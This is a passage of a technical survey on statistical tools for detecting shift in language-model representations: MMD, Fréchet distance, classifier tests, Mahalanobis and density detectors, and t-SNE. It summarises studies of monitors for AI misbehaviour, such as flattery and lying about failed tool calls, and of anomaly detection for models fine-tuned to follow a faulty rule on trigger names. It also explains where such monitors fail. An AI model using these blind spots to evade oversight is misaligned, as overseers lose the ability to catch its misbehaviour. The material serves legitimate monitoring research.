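One way to choose a kernel is to set aside part of the data, pick the kernel with the highest ratio of estimated MMD² to its standard deviation on that part, and run the test on the rest, as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes. Another is to combine many kernels in one test that corrects for the number tried. In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's experiments, one such test, MMDAgg, detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs in every space, but took about 16 times as much computing time as a single kernel. Both methods look for the kernel that makes a difference easiest to detect. This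 is sensible for a yes-or-no test, but it doesn't show which of two batches has moved further, because the best kernel may differ between batches.

MMD values are comparable only at the same bandwidth. For example, batch A's squared MMD is 0.176 at s = 2 and 0.018 at s = 0.2. If a developer recomputes the median for every new batch of outputs, s grows as the outputs move away, so the scale changes along with the shift it is supposed to measure. Fixing s from the labelled set alone avoids this.

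### Power in high dimensions

Representations often have thousands of dimensions, and MMD had a reputation for working well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues attribute this reputation partly to people confusing estimation with testing. The error in the estimated MMD shrinks with the sample size at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. But the true MMD can shrink as dimensions are added, which makes it harder to detect when the estimation error stays the same.

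Whether power falls also depends on how the difference between P and Q grows with the dimension. Suppose that P is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every direction, and Q is a shifted copy of it. If every added coordinate is shifted too, P and Q become easier to tell apart as the dimension rises, and some earlier experiments were designed this way. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the KL divergence constant, which here means shifting only one coordinate. In their simulations of such shifts, power fell as the dimension rose at every bandwidth they tried. The median rule did best for Gaussians, but much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

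Their approximate formula for the Gaussian case is

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (s² (1 + 2σ²/s²)^(d/2 + 1)),

where d is the number of dimensions. For a shift of one standard deviation and s at the median distance, which is about σ√(2d), this gives 0.028 in 10 dimensions and 0.00007 in 4,096. A bandwidth that does not grow with the dimension is far worse. With s = σ in 100 dimensions the squared MMD is below 10⁻²⁴, because nearly all pairs are many bandwidths apart.

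The small value matters because the noise shrinks more slowly. With a wide bandwidth, the test in effect estimates the squared distance between the means, which is σ² here in any dimension. With n texts in each set and d dimensions, the standard deviation of that estimate is about σ²√(8d)/n when nothing has shifted. For 100 texts per set, this is 0.09σ² in 10 dimensions and 1.8σ² in 4,096, so a shift that is easy to detect in 10 dimensions would usually be missed in 4,096.

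Anisotropy changes this calculation because, when most of the variance lies along a few directions, the noise resembles that of a space with far fewer dimensions. But the noise comes from those high-variance directions, and it can hide a shift along a low-variance direction, like batch B's.

*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) works out how fast the sample must grow with the dimension. The test statistic is the unbiased estimate divided by an estimate of its standard deviation. If nothing has shifted, the distribution of this ratio approaches a standard normal as the sample and the dimension both grow, so researchers can use a fixed threshold instead of hundreds of shuffles. The approximation is decent even for small samples. With 25 vectors per set in 50 dimensions, tests at the 5% level wrongly rejected equality in 5.7% to 7.0% of simulations.

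The sample size that guarantees high power depends on what has changed. In some of the cases that Gao and Shao analyse, with p dimensions, the conditions are as follows:

| Difference between the two sets | Sample size that suffices |
|---|---|
| Large shift in the means or variances of many coordinates | Any that grows |
| Weaker shift in means and variances, growing like √p in total | Must grow faster than p |
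| Equal means, modest difference in covariances | Must grow faster than p² |
| Equal means and covariances, difference in third or fourth moments | Must grow faster than p³ to p⁵ |

These are rates of growth, so they don't determine how many texts a given test needs, but the square of 4,096 is about 17 million. The proofs also assume that most coordinates are independent, which may not be true of representations.

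*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) proves that if P and Q have equal means and covariances, and the sample size grows more slowly than p^1.5, where p is the number of dimensions, the MMD test rejects no more often than it would by chance. For 4,096 dimensions, p^1.5 is about 262,000. With a few thousand texts, the test therefore mostly responds to differences in means and overall variance, so the fact that MMD is zero only for equal distributions is of little practical use.

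More data helps. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that, on image representations, the median rule detected the rotation in every run once each set had 10,000 items.

### Why a significant result may say little

The null hypothesis of the permutation test is that P and Q are equal. With a language model's outputs, researchers often know beforehand that the two distributions differ, for example because the labelled texts came from a different writer or an earlier version of the policy. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, trained their probes on messages written by GPT-4o. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* notes that, given a large enough sample, an MMD test rejects equality whenever the true MMD is above zero, however small it is. When the texts come from a different writer and the sample is large, a p-value of 0.001 therefore mainly reflects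 the sample size.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared generative models with real data in ten cases. The tests rejected equality in all ten with every kernel setting except a narrow bandwidth, which failed to reject in one case. Such uniform results don't show which of the ten has the largest shift. They also found that duplicates can produce a significant result by themselves. When resampling left duplicates in 8% to 10% of one sample, the more sensitive tests rejected equality in every run, although nothing else had changed. Language models sometimes repeat themselves word for word, so duplicates could have the same effect in text.

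A non-significant result isn't evidence that the sets are close, since the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Liu and Gandy therefore reverse the hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least some margin θ, so rejecting it supports closeness with a controlled error rate. One version of the test uses a normal approximation and rejects the null hypothesis too often when θ is small. A version based on resampling avoids this but has less power.

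Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, keep the usual direction of the test but add a tolerance ε and test whether the distance exceeds it. Ordinary shuffling no longer gives a valid threshold, because two sets within the tolerance may still differ, which makes their vectors not interchangeable. The threshold comes from a normal approximation instead.

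Both methods need a margin, and an MMD of 0.1 can be interpreted only in relation to the kernel. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the distance between a known pair of datasets as the margin and testing whether a new pair is further apart. A developer could, for example, use the distance between the labelled set and an earlier batch on which people had checked the reward model's accuracy. The developer would still need labelled outputs to find out whether a greater distance goes with lower accuracy.

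Zhou and colleagues also found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easy they are to tell apart. They held the squared MMD at 0.005 and varied how concentrated the distributions were. With 50 items per sample, more concentrated pairs gave smaller p-values. To give concentrated pairs a larger distance, they therefore divide the squared MMD by 4K − E k(X, X′) − E k(Y, Y′), where K is the kernel's largest value. The corrected distance still depends on the bandwidth. In the two-batch example, where K = 1, it is 0.061 for A and 0.046 for B at s = 2, but 0.005 for A and 0.020 for B at s = 0.2.

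### Fréchet distance

The *Fréchet distance* needs no bandwidth. It is best known from image generation, where researchers use it to compare the representations of generated and real images. They summarise each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and compute

|μ_P − μ_Q|² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If both sets are Gaussian, this is the smallest average squared distance over which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. It is a squared distance, although researchers usually report it under the plain name.

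In the two-batch example the covariances are equal, so only the first term remains, giving 4 for batch A and 1 for batch B, the squares of the plain distances between the means. When the coordinates are uncorrelated in both sets, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations. Tripling the standard deviation along the second axis, from 0.2 to 0.6, would add 0.16, the same as raising it from 2 to 2.4 along the first. Like the plain distance, the measure gives most weight to the axes with large values.

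The Fréchet distance misses any difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. Suppose one coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the labelled set, but is always 1 or −1, with equal probability, in the outputs. The Fréchet distance is zero, even though the outputs form two groups and none lies near 0, where labelled texts are most common.

The Fréchet distance is also hard to estimate in high dimensions. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer texts than dimensions, many of its directions have no estimated variance at all. Chance differences between the samples also make the estimated distance too large. If each dimension has unit variance and each set has 1,000 texts, the term for the means alone averages about 8.2 when nothing has shifted, whereas a real shift of one standard deviation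 along one axis adds only 1. A null split, which compares two random halves of the same data, shows how large the distance is without a shift. This baseline falls as the sample grows, so Fréchet distances from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

The bias does not invalidate a permutation test, because the shuffled sets have the same bias. In experiments by Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, a permutation test on the Fréchet distance detected the rotation in every run in one music space and one audio space, where MMD with the median rule nearly always missed it. In spaces with 2,048 dimensions, where they used only 390 items per set, the Fréchet test detected the weaker changes in 25% to 80% of runs. When they removed half of the largest cluster from a sample and corrected for the resulting change in the mean, both the Fréchet distance and MMD with the median rule usually missed the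 removal.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Researchers can also train a classifier to guess which set a vector comes from. They label each vector by its origin, train on part of the data and measure accuracy on the rest. With sets of equal size, accuracy near 50% means this classifier found no usable difference.

The best possible accuracy depends on the *density ratio*, which is how many times more probable a vector is under one distribution than under the other. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Noise Classifier*, derive this from Bayes' rule. If both sets are equally large, with densities p for the labelled set and q for the outputs, a vector x is an output with probability

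1 / (1 + p(x)/q(x)).

The best classifier therefore answers "output" wherever q(x) is larger than p(x).

In the two-batch example, the boundary lies halfway between the two means. Batch A's mean is one standard deviation from the labelled mean along its axis, so the boundary is half a standard deviation from each, and 69% of the vectors fall on the correct side. Batch B's mean is five standard deviations away, and the best possible accuracy is 99.4%. By this measure B has moved much further than A, the opposite of the Fréchet result. Adding dimensions in which the two sets are identical lowers MMD's power but not the best possible accuracy, although that accuracy becomes harder to reach with a real classifier.

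Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of how to apply a trained system to a new kind of data, express this accuracy as the *A-distance*. It is twice the largest difference between a region's probability under P and its probability under Q, among all regions that a chosen family of classifiers can mark out. They estimate it as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error rate on held-out data. The estimate is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it makes no mistakes. For the best classifiers, it is 0.77 for batch A and 1.98 for batch B.

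Classifier accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can't rank large shifts. If batch B moved twice as far, its best accuracy could rise only from 99.4% to almost 100%, although the head might now give its texts very different scores. If every output opens with a stock phrase that never occurs in the labelled set, and the representation encodes that phrase, a classifier may also reach 100%, even if the phrase doesn't affect the head's scores.

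The result also depends on the classifier's *capacity*, meaning how complicated a boundary it can draw. Suppose one coordinate has mean 0 in both sets but a standard deviation of 1 in the labelled set and 3 in the outputs. Logistic regression on that coordinate learns a weight of zero and stays at 50%, because neither side of zero is more typical of the outputs. A classifier that can also use the square of the coordinate can reach 74%. An A-distance near zero from a linear classifier therefore rules out little more than a difference in means. That may be enough for predicting the average score of a linear head, which depends only on the mean vector, but not for predicting how many alarms a probe raises, since a wider spread of scores can push more texts over the threshold.

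A classifier with more capacity is more likely to *overfit*, which means learning accidental features of its training examples. In 4,096 dimensions, even a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 labelled texts from 1,000 outputs without error when both sets come from the same distribution. Accuracy on the training data is therefore useless as a measure of shift. Overfitting lowers accuracy on held-out data, because the accidental features do not recur there. Held-out accuracy can therefore stay near 50% when the sets really differ, and it usually underestimates what the best classifier could achieve.

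Holding data back also leaves fewer texts for training the classifier and for testing it. With 400 held-out texts, the accuracy of guessing varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 53% could easily be chance. If the A-distance rises between two checks during the model's training, the cause could be a larger training sample for the classifier or better tuning, unless the developer kept both the same.

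## Mahalanobis distance and other density estimates

Most of the measures so far compare whole samples, so they cannot show whether a single output is unusual. To score single outputs, researchers fit a probability distribution to the labelled representations and calculate its *density* (probability per unit of volume) at each output's vector. A low density suggests that the labelled set contains few texts like that output. The value depends on the coordinates, so researchers mostly rank outputs by density or compare the density with a threshold.

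### One Gaussian

The simplest choice is a single Gaussian with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the labelled vectors. Its density at a vector x falls as the *Mahalanobis distance* grows:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance D is a point's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations along each direction. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, you compute D² by dividing each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

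In the two-batch example, the Mahalanobis distance is 1 for batch A's mean and 5 for batch B's. Batch B has moved further by both this measure and classifier accuracy.

If the labelled vectors follow a Gaussian in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A simple test flags every output whose D² is above the 95th percentile of this distribution. In two dimensions this threshold is 5.99, and the test flags about 13% of batch A's vectors and more than 99% of batch B's. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, a measure developed for reward models, builds on the same idea.

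A single Gaussian fits badly when the labelled texts form separate clusters, because its density is highest between them, where there may be no texts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, therefore uses one mean for safe texts and another for unsafe ones, with a shared covariance matrix, and flags any input that is too far from both. Like many such systems, it averages each text's token vectors before measuring distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows with a toy example that this can hide a shift, because two kinds of text can have different token vectors but the same average.

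### A large shift that single outputs do not show

In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance of a normal item averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Suppose the outputs move by five standard deviations along one direction and stay the same in all others. Batch B's shift was this large and was obvious in two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, it adds only 25 to the average squared distance, less than a third of its standard deviation. A threshold that flags 5% of normal items would flag about 8.5% of the shifted ones.

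The same shift is clear in a batch of 1,000 outputs. The average of 1,000 squared distances has a standard error of 2.9, so an increase of 25 is almost nine standard errors. The shift is even clearer in the squared distance of the average vector, which is about 4.1 without the shift, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and about 29 with it. Averaging the vectors cancels most of the noise in the other 4,095 directions, but it also hides any change in spread that doesn't move the mean.

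### Too few texts for the covariance matrix

These figures assume that the covariance matrix is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the labelled texts, and the errors can be large. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction and the estimate comes from 8,192 texts in 4,096 dimensions. Along its own axes, the estimated matrix then has variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. The variances that are too small inflate distances by more than the others reduce them. With n labelled texts, the average squared distance of a fresh text from the same source is about

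d · n / (n − d),

which here is 8,192, twice the expected value. The textbook 5% threshold is about 4,246, so the test flags practically every fresh text even though nothing has shifted.

The squared distances of the texts used for the fit still average almost exactly 4,096, so the problem is not visible in them. Comparing outputs with those texts would therefore show a large shift even if there were none. More data reduces the problem slowly. With 40,960 labelled texts, ten for every dimension, the squared distances of fresh texts average about 4,551, and the threshold still flags more than 99% of them. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the distance is undefined.

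### Shrinkage and fewer dimensions

*Shrinkage* makes the estimate more stable by replacing Σ with

(1 − a)Σ + a·t·I,

where t is the average variance of the coordinates, I is the identity matrix and a is a number between 0 and 1. This pulls all the variances towards the same value, so that none stays close to zero. The Ledoit–Wolf method is a common way to choose a from the data.

Researchers can also fit the Gaussian in fewer dimensions, using principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions along which the labelled vectors vary most. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), combines PCA with shrinkage.

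Both remedies can hide a shift along a direction in which the labelled texts barely vary, as the two-batch example shows:

| Covariance used | Distance of A's mean | Distance of B's mean |
|---|---|---|
| True covariance | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Shrinkage with a = 0.1 | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| Shrinkage with a = 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| First axis only | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Strong shrinkage restores the order given by plain distance, and dropping the second axis removes batch B's shift. This may matter in practice. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the last token's vector in successive layers and reports that the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates that normally vary little.

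A diagonal covariance matrix keeps every coordinate but ignores the correlations between them, so it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each. But it can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose two coordinates have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99, and an output is one unit above the mean in the first and one unit below it in the second. Its Mahalanobis distance is 14 with the full covariance matrix, but only 1.4 without the correlations.

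### Thresholds from held-out texts

These remedies don't make the chi-squared threshold reliable, because real representations may not be Gaussian. It is safer to set aside some labelled texts before fitting, score them afterwards, and use, for example, the 99th percentile of their scores as the threshold. About 1% of new texts from the same source will then score above this threshold, even if the covariance estimate is poor.

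In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, including extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They then fitted a Gaussian to a guard model's final-layer vectors for safe training conversations, and added a multiple of each conversation's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian to the guard model's score. With the threshold set to flag 1% of safe held-out conversations, the average share of misbehaviour detected rose from 38.8% to 44.8%. The share rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks, but only from 0.0% to 1.8% for insecure code.

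The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to conversations like the held-out ones. When Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut the false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6%, and the average share of misbehaviour detected stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues do not report whether misbehaviour in Swahili became harder to detect.

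If the network gives an unfamiliar text a vector similar to those of the training data, no threshold will detect it. Feng and colleagues suspect that this is why many of their test conversations looked similar to the training data in representation space. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) call this problem *feature collapse* in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, an earlier study of image classifiers and regression models. They found that densities from early layers were more likely to mark new data as unfamiliar than densities from later layers.

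### Kernel density estimates and nearest neighbours

A *kernel density estimate* can follow clusters of any shape. It centres a small bump on every labelled vector xᵢ and averages their heights at x:

p(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(x − xᵢ),

where K is usually a narrow Gaussian whose width is again called the bandwidth. The main cost is that researchers must store every labelled vector and compare each output with all of them. At four bytes per number, 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions take up 1.6 gigabytes. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, use density estimates to keep medical and other control systems close to their training data. They save time by summing over only the nearest vectors.

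In high dimensions, the nearest vector often dominates the sum in a kernel density estimate. With 4,096 independent coordinates of unit variance and a bandwidth of 1, the contributions of two labelled vectors typically differ by a factor of more than 10³⁰. A bandwidth wide enough for many vectors to contribute is also a problem, because the density then depends mostly on the distance from the overall mean.

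A simpler score is the distance to the nearest labelled vector, or to the tenth nearest, which is less sensitive to a single stray text. Neither version needs a bandwidth or a covariance matrix. In the two-batch example with 10,000 labelled texts, the nearest one is typically about 0.01 from batch A's mean and 0.4 from batch B's, so this score also places B further away. In high dimensions, this score, like the Mahalanobis distance, changes little when vectors shift along a single direction. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates of unit variance are about 90.5 apart, and a five-standard-deviation shift along one direction raises this only to 90.6. High-variance directions can also dominate the score, as they can with MMD.

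The *local outlier factor* adjusts for regions where labelled texts are sparse. It compares an output's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared this score with the Mahalanobis distance. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted the detectors to easy Alice prompts and tested them on harder prompts of both kinds with new names. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a random Bob prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice prompt. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

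The local outlier factor averaged an AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. The two scores' results had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the choice between them mattered little. Performance depended much more on the task. On Llama, the detectors averaged at least 0.89 on every kind of arithmetic but only 0.53 on judging sentiment, although the model had also learned to treat the two groups of names differently in that task.

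### Learned generative models

Researchers can also train a neural network to model the distribution. A *normalizing flow* turns each vector x into a vector f(x) that follows a simple known distribution, using only reversible steps. The log-density of x is then

log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p₀ is the simple density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f. The second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

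In Johnston and colleagues' tests on Llama, a flow's density had an average AUROC of only 0.581. The Mahalanobis distance calculated from the same flow's outputs, f(x), reached 0.737, which is no better than the distance on the original vectors. The gap was much larger on addition problems, where the density scored 0.475 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.994. The density may have done worse because they trained the flow on the model before fine-tuning, so it was not specific to the easy Alice prompts, whereas the Mahalanobis distance used those prompts' mean and covariance.

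A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise that has been added to the data. It does not directly give a density, and estimating one can take about 1,000 denoising steps per item, although Tumay and colleagues use only 20 to 50.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion token vectors from the middle layer of Llama models processing web pages. For the smaller Llama, their largest diffusion model had 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU. The fit was close but not perfect, with a Fréchet distance of 0.53 between 50,000 generated vectors and 50,000 real ones, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real vectors.

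Luo and colleagues suggest that a high denoising error might identify unusual vectors, but they do not test this. A typical labelled set has far fewer than a billion vectors, which may be too few to train a denoising model. A model trained on web pages avoids this shortage, but it estimates what is common on web pages, which may be rare in the labelled set.

### Why foreign data can look more probable

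The best-known failure of density estimates is assigning a higher density to images unlike the training data than to images like it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on photographs of animals and vehicles. New photographs of the same kind averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value, while pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so the flow assigned the house numbers a much higher density. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five flows did not solve it.

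One proposed explanation for the house-number pictures' higher density is that they have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. Making images greyer, which also reduces their variation, raised their density too.

A single Gaussian has the same property. In 4,096 dimensions with unit variance, the density is highest at the mean, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell about 64 (√4,096) units away. A vector exactly at the mean has a squared distance of 0, which is 45 standard deviations below the average for samples, but a test that flags only large distances would accept it.

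*Typicality* is the idea that a normal item should have a density close to the average for normal items. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) used this idea to test batches in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They average −log p(x) over the batch, subtract the average for the training data and flag the batch if the difference is large in either direction. They set the threshold using random batches of held-out data. With a flow trained on the photographs, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

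Two different kinds of data can still have the same average log-density. Another of their models, trained on pictures of clothing, assigned almost the same densities to pictures of letters as to pictures of clothing, so the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters.

### Reversed rankings in language models

The same kind of reversal has since appeared in language models. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, summarised each text by nine numbers that describe how a small Qwen model's representations change from layer to layer. For each task, Saghir fitted a Gaussian to 200 to 250 normal texts and ranked new ones by Mahalanobis distance. On hate speech, the AUROC was 0.444, so hateful texts tended to be closer to the reference set than harmless ones. A linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.644 on the same nine numbers, so they did contain useful information. Ironic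 tweets also tended to be closer to the reference set than other tweets, both by Mahalanobis distance (AUROC 0.435) and by distance to the ten nearest neighbours.

To explain the reversal, Saghir splits the average squared distance of a group with mean ν and covariance C into two parts:

average D² = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C).

The first part is the squared distance from the reference mean to the group's centre, and the second is the group's spread around that centre. For hate speech, the centre term was 0.38 higher than for harmless texts, but the spread term was 2.08 lower. The centre of the hateful texts was therefore further from the reference mean, although the individual texts were closer to it on average.

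In 4,096 dimensions, a small change in spread can outweigh a large shift in the mean. If the outputs' standard deviations are 1% smaller than the labelled set's in every direction, the average squared distance falls by about 82, while a five-standard-deviation shift in the mean adds only 25. Longer responses could reduce the spread in this way when researchers average the token vectors.

Saghir compared only texts of similar length. On spam, matching for length lowered the AUROC of another score based on internal representations from 0.919 to 0.530. The Mahalanobis distance still ranked spam correctly, with an AUROC of 0.742 on new examples. It was clearly better than chance in five of ten further comparisons, and the results of the other five were inconclusive, so reversal is a risk in particular tasks rather than a general rule.

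### Relative distances and several statistics

One proposed remedy is to rescale the vectors. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) evens out vector lengths in image networks by an amount chosen from the reference data alone, which often improved detection. Saghir scaled the centred vectors to length one on a set of toxic online comments. This raised the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.521, but the uncertainty interval still included chance.

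The *relative Mahalanobis distance* corrects for variation unrelated to the labelled set. Researchers fit a second Gaussian to a broad background collection, such as general web text, and subtract each output's squared distance under it from the squared distance under the Gaussian fitted to the labelled set. Up to a constant, the difference is twice the log of the ratio of background density to labelled density.

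Suppose the two Gaussians have the same mean and differ in only ten of 4,096 directions, where the background's standard deviation is five times larger. The other 4,086 directions cancel exactly. A five-standard-deviation shift along one of the ten adds 24 to a score whose standard deviation is about 4.3, which is large enough to detect in a single output. The same shift along any other direction doesn't change the score, so the method depends heavily on the choice of background. In preliminary experiments on their fine-tuned models, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified version did worse than the ordinary distance.

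Another approach is to record several statistics instead of one. Density of states estimation (DoSE), a 2021 method that Saghir cites, calculates several statistics from a generative model and estimates their distribution for normal data. It then flags items with unusual combinations, including unusually low values. For a batch of outputs, researchers could similarly track the centre and spread terms separately, so that a more distant centre and a tighter spread no longer cancel. This would not help with a single output, which has no spread.

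## t-SNE plots

Researchers also compare sets of representations by eye. They plot every vector as a point in two dimensions, colour the labelled texts and the outputs differently, and check whether the colours mix. Some published plots show reward-hacked responses, which earn high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. The best-known method is *t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It aims to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours, and most other features of the plot are unreliable.

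### From distances to a map

The algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. For a text i with vector xᵢ, the probability of picking text j as a neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / (2σᵢ²)) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / (2σᵢ²)),

where the sum runs over all texts except i. Each text has its own width σᵢ, which is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.

The user sets these widths indirectly, by choosing a *perplexity*. The perplexity of text i is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of its probabilities in bits. If those probabilities were spread evenly over 30 other texts, the perplexity would be 30, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with non-negligible probability. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggest values from 5 to 50. For each text, the algorithm searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity. It then combines the two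 probabilities for each pair of texts into one number, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of texts.

On the map, where text i has the position yᵢ, the similarity of a pair is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all pairs. This function has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly with distance. A Gaussian with 2σ² = 1 falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.018 at a distance of 2. Before normalisation, the map's similarity reaches those values at distances of 1.3 and 7.3. A moderate gap between vectors therefore becomes a wide gap on the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this function because a plane has too little room. Eleven points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane.

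Finally, the algorithm moves the points in small steps to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). Pairs that are too far apart on the map attract each other, and pairs that are too close repel. Separating two near neighbours adds a lot to the divergence, but putting two distant texts side by side adds little.

UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, also arranges points on a map to match their neighbour similarities. It links each text to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and subtracts the distance to the nearest one before computing similarities (*UMAP*, 2018). Unlike t-SNE, it does not normalise the similarities over all pairs, and it pushes each point away from only a random sample of the others. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) show in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* that this sampling weakens the repulsion, so UMAP plots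 resemble t-SNE plots with stronger attraction. Clusters in UMAP plots are usually more compact than in t-SNE plots.

### Distance, size and density

The distance between two clusters on the map is a poor measure of their distance in representation space. Suppose the two-batch example has 1,000 labelled texts and 1,000 outputs from batch B. At a perplexity of 30, the typical width is below 0.1, while batch B's mean is 1 away from the labelled mean, so nearly all of batch B's neighbour probability stays within the batch. Moving the batch ten times further away would hardly change the probabilities, so the map would look much the same.

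Cluster size in a t-SNE plot does not reliably show how spread out the points are in representation space. t-SNE chooses the width of the Gaussian around each point to match a fixed perplexity, so if all the distances within an isolated cluster grow tenfold, the widths do too, and every probability stays the same. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they come out about the same size. Density is lost for the same reason, so a model's outputs may fill a broad region of the map even if training has made them nearly identical.

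A reader also cannot use a t-SNE plot to estimate the share of outputs that lie outside the labelled data. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled two groups of 75 points around the same centre in 50 dimensions, with one group 50 times tighter than the other. t-SNE greatly enlarged the tight group, and at a perplexity of 50 the other points formed a ring around it. If the tight group were outputs and the other group were labelled texts, the outputs would appear to fill a large region without labelled texts, although they lie in the middle of the labelled data.

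### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The most serious weakness is that adding a constant C to every squared distance does not change the map. In the formula for p(j|i), the constant multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/(2σᵢ²)), so this factor cancels. This is true for any width σᵢ, so the search also chooses the same widths.

Suppose that the squared distance is 1 between any two texts in the same group and 4 between texts in different groups. Adding 1,000 gives the following:

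| | Original vectors | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances within and between groups | 1 and 4 | 1,001 and 1,004 |
| Distances within and between groups | 1 and 2 | 31.64 and 31.69 |
| Odds of picking a given text in the same group over one in the other, if 2σ² = 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.0015 |

The *silhouette score* measures how well separated the groups are. For each text, it takes the average distance to texts in the nearest other group, subtracts the average distance to other texts in its own group, and divides by the larger of the two. In the original data, the other group is on average twice as far from a text as its own group is. After the change, the other group is only 0.15% farther away than the text's own group, but the plot still shows the same two clusters.

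Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) turn this into a general theorem in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For any dataset that divides into groups with a positive silhouette score, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset that has that fraction of the original's score and exactly the same possible final t-SNE maps at every perplexity. They built such a counterpart to real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

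Conversely, a second theorem shows that any two maps t-SNE can produce for n points can come from datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes produced completely different plots. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

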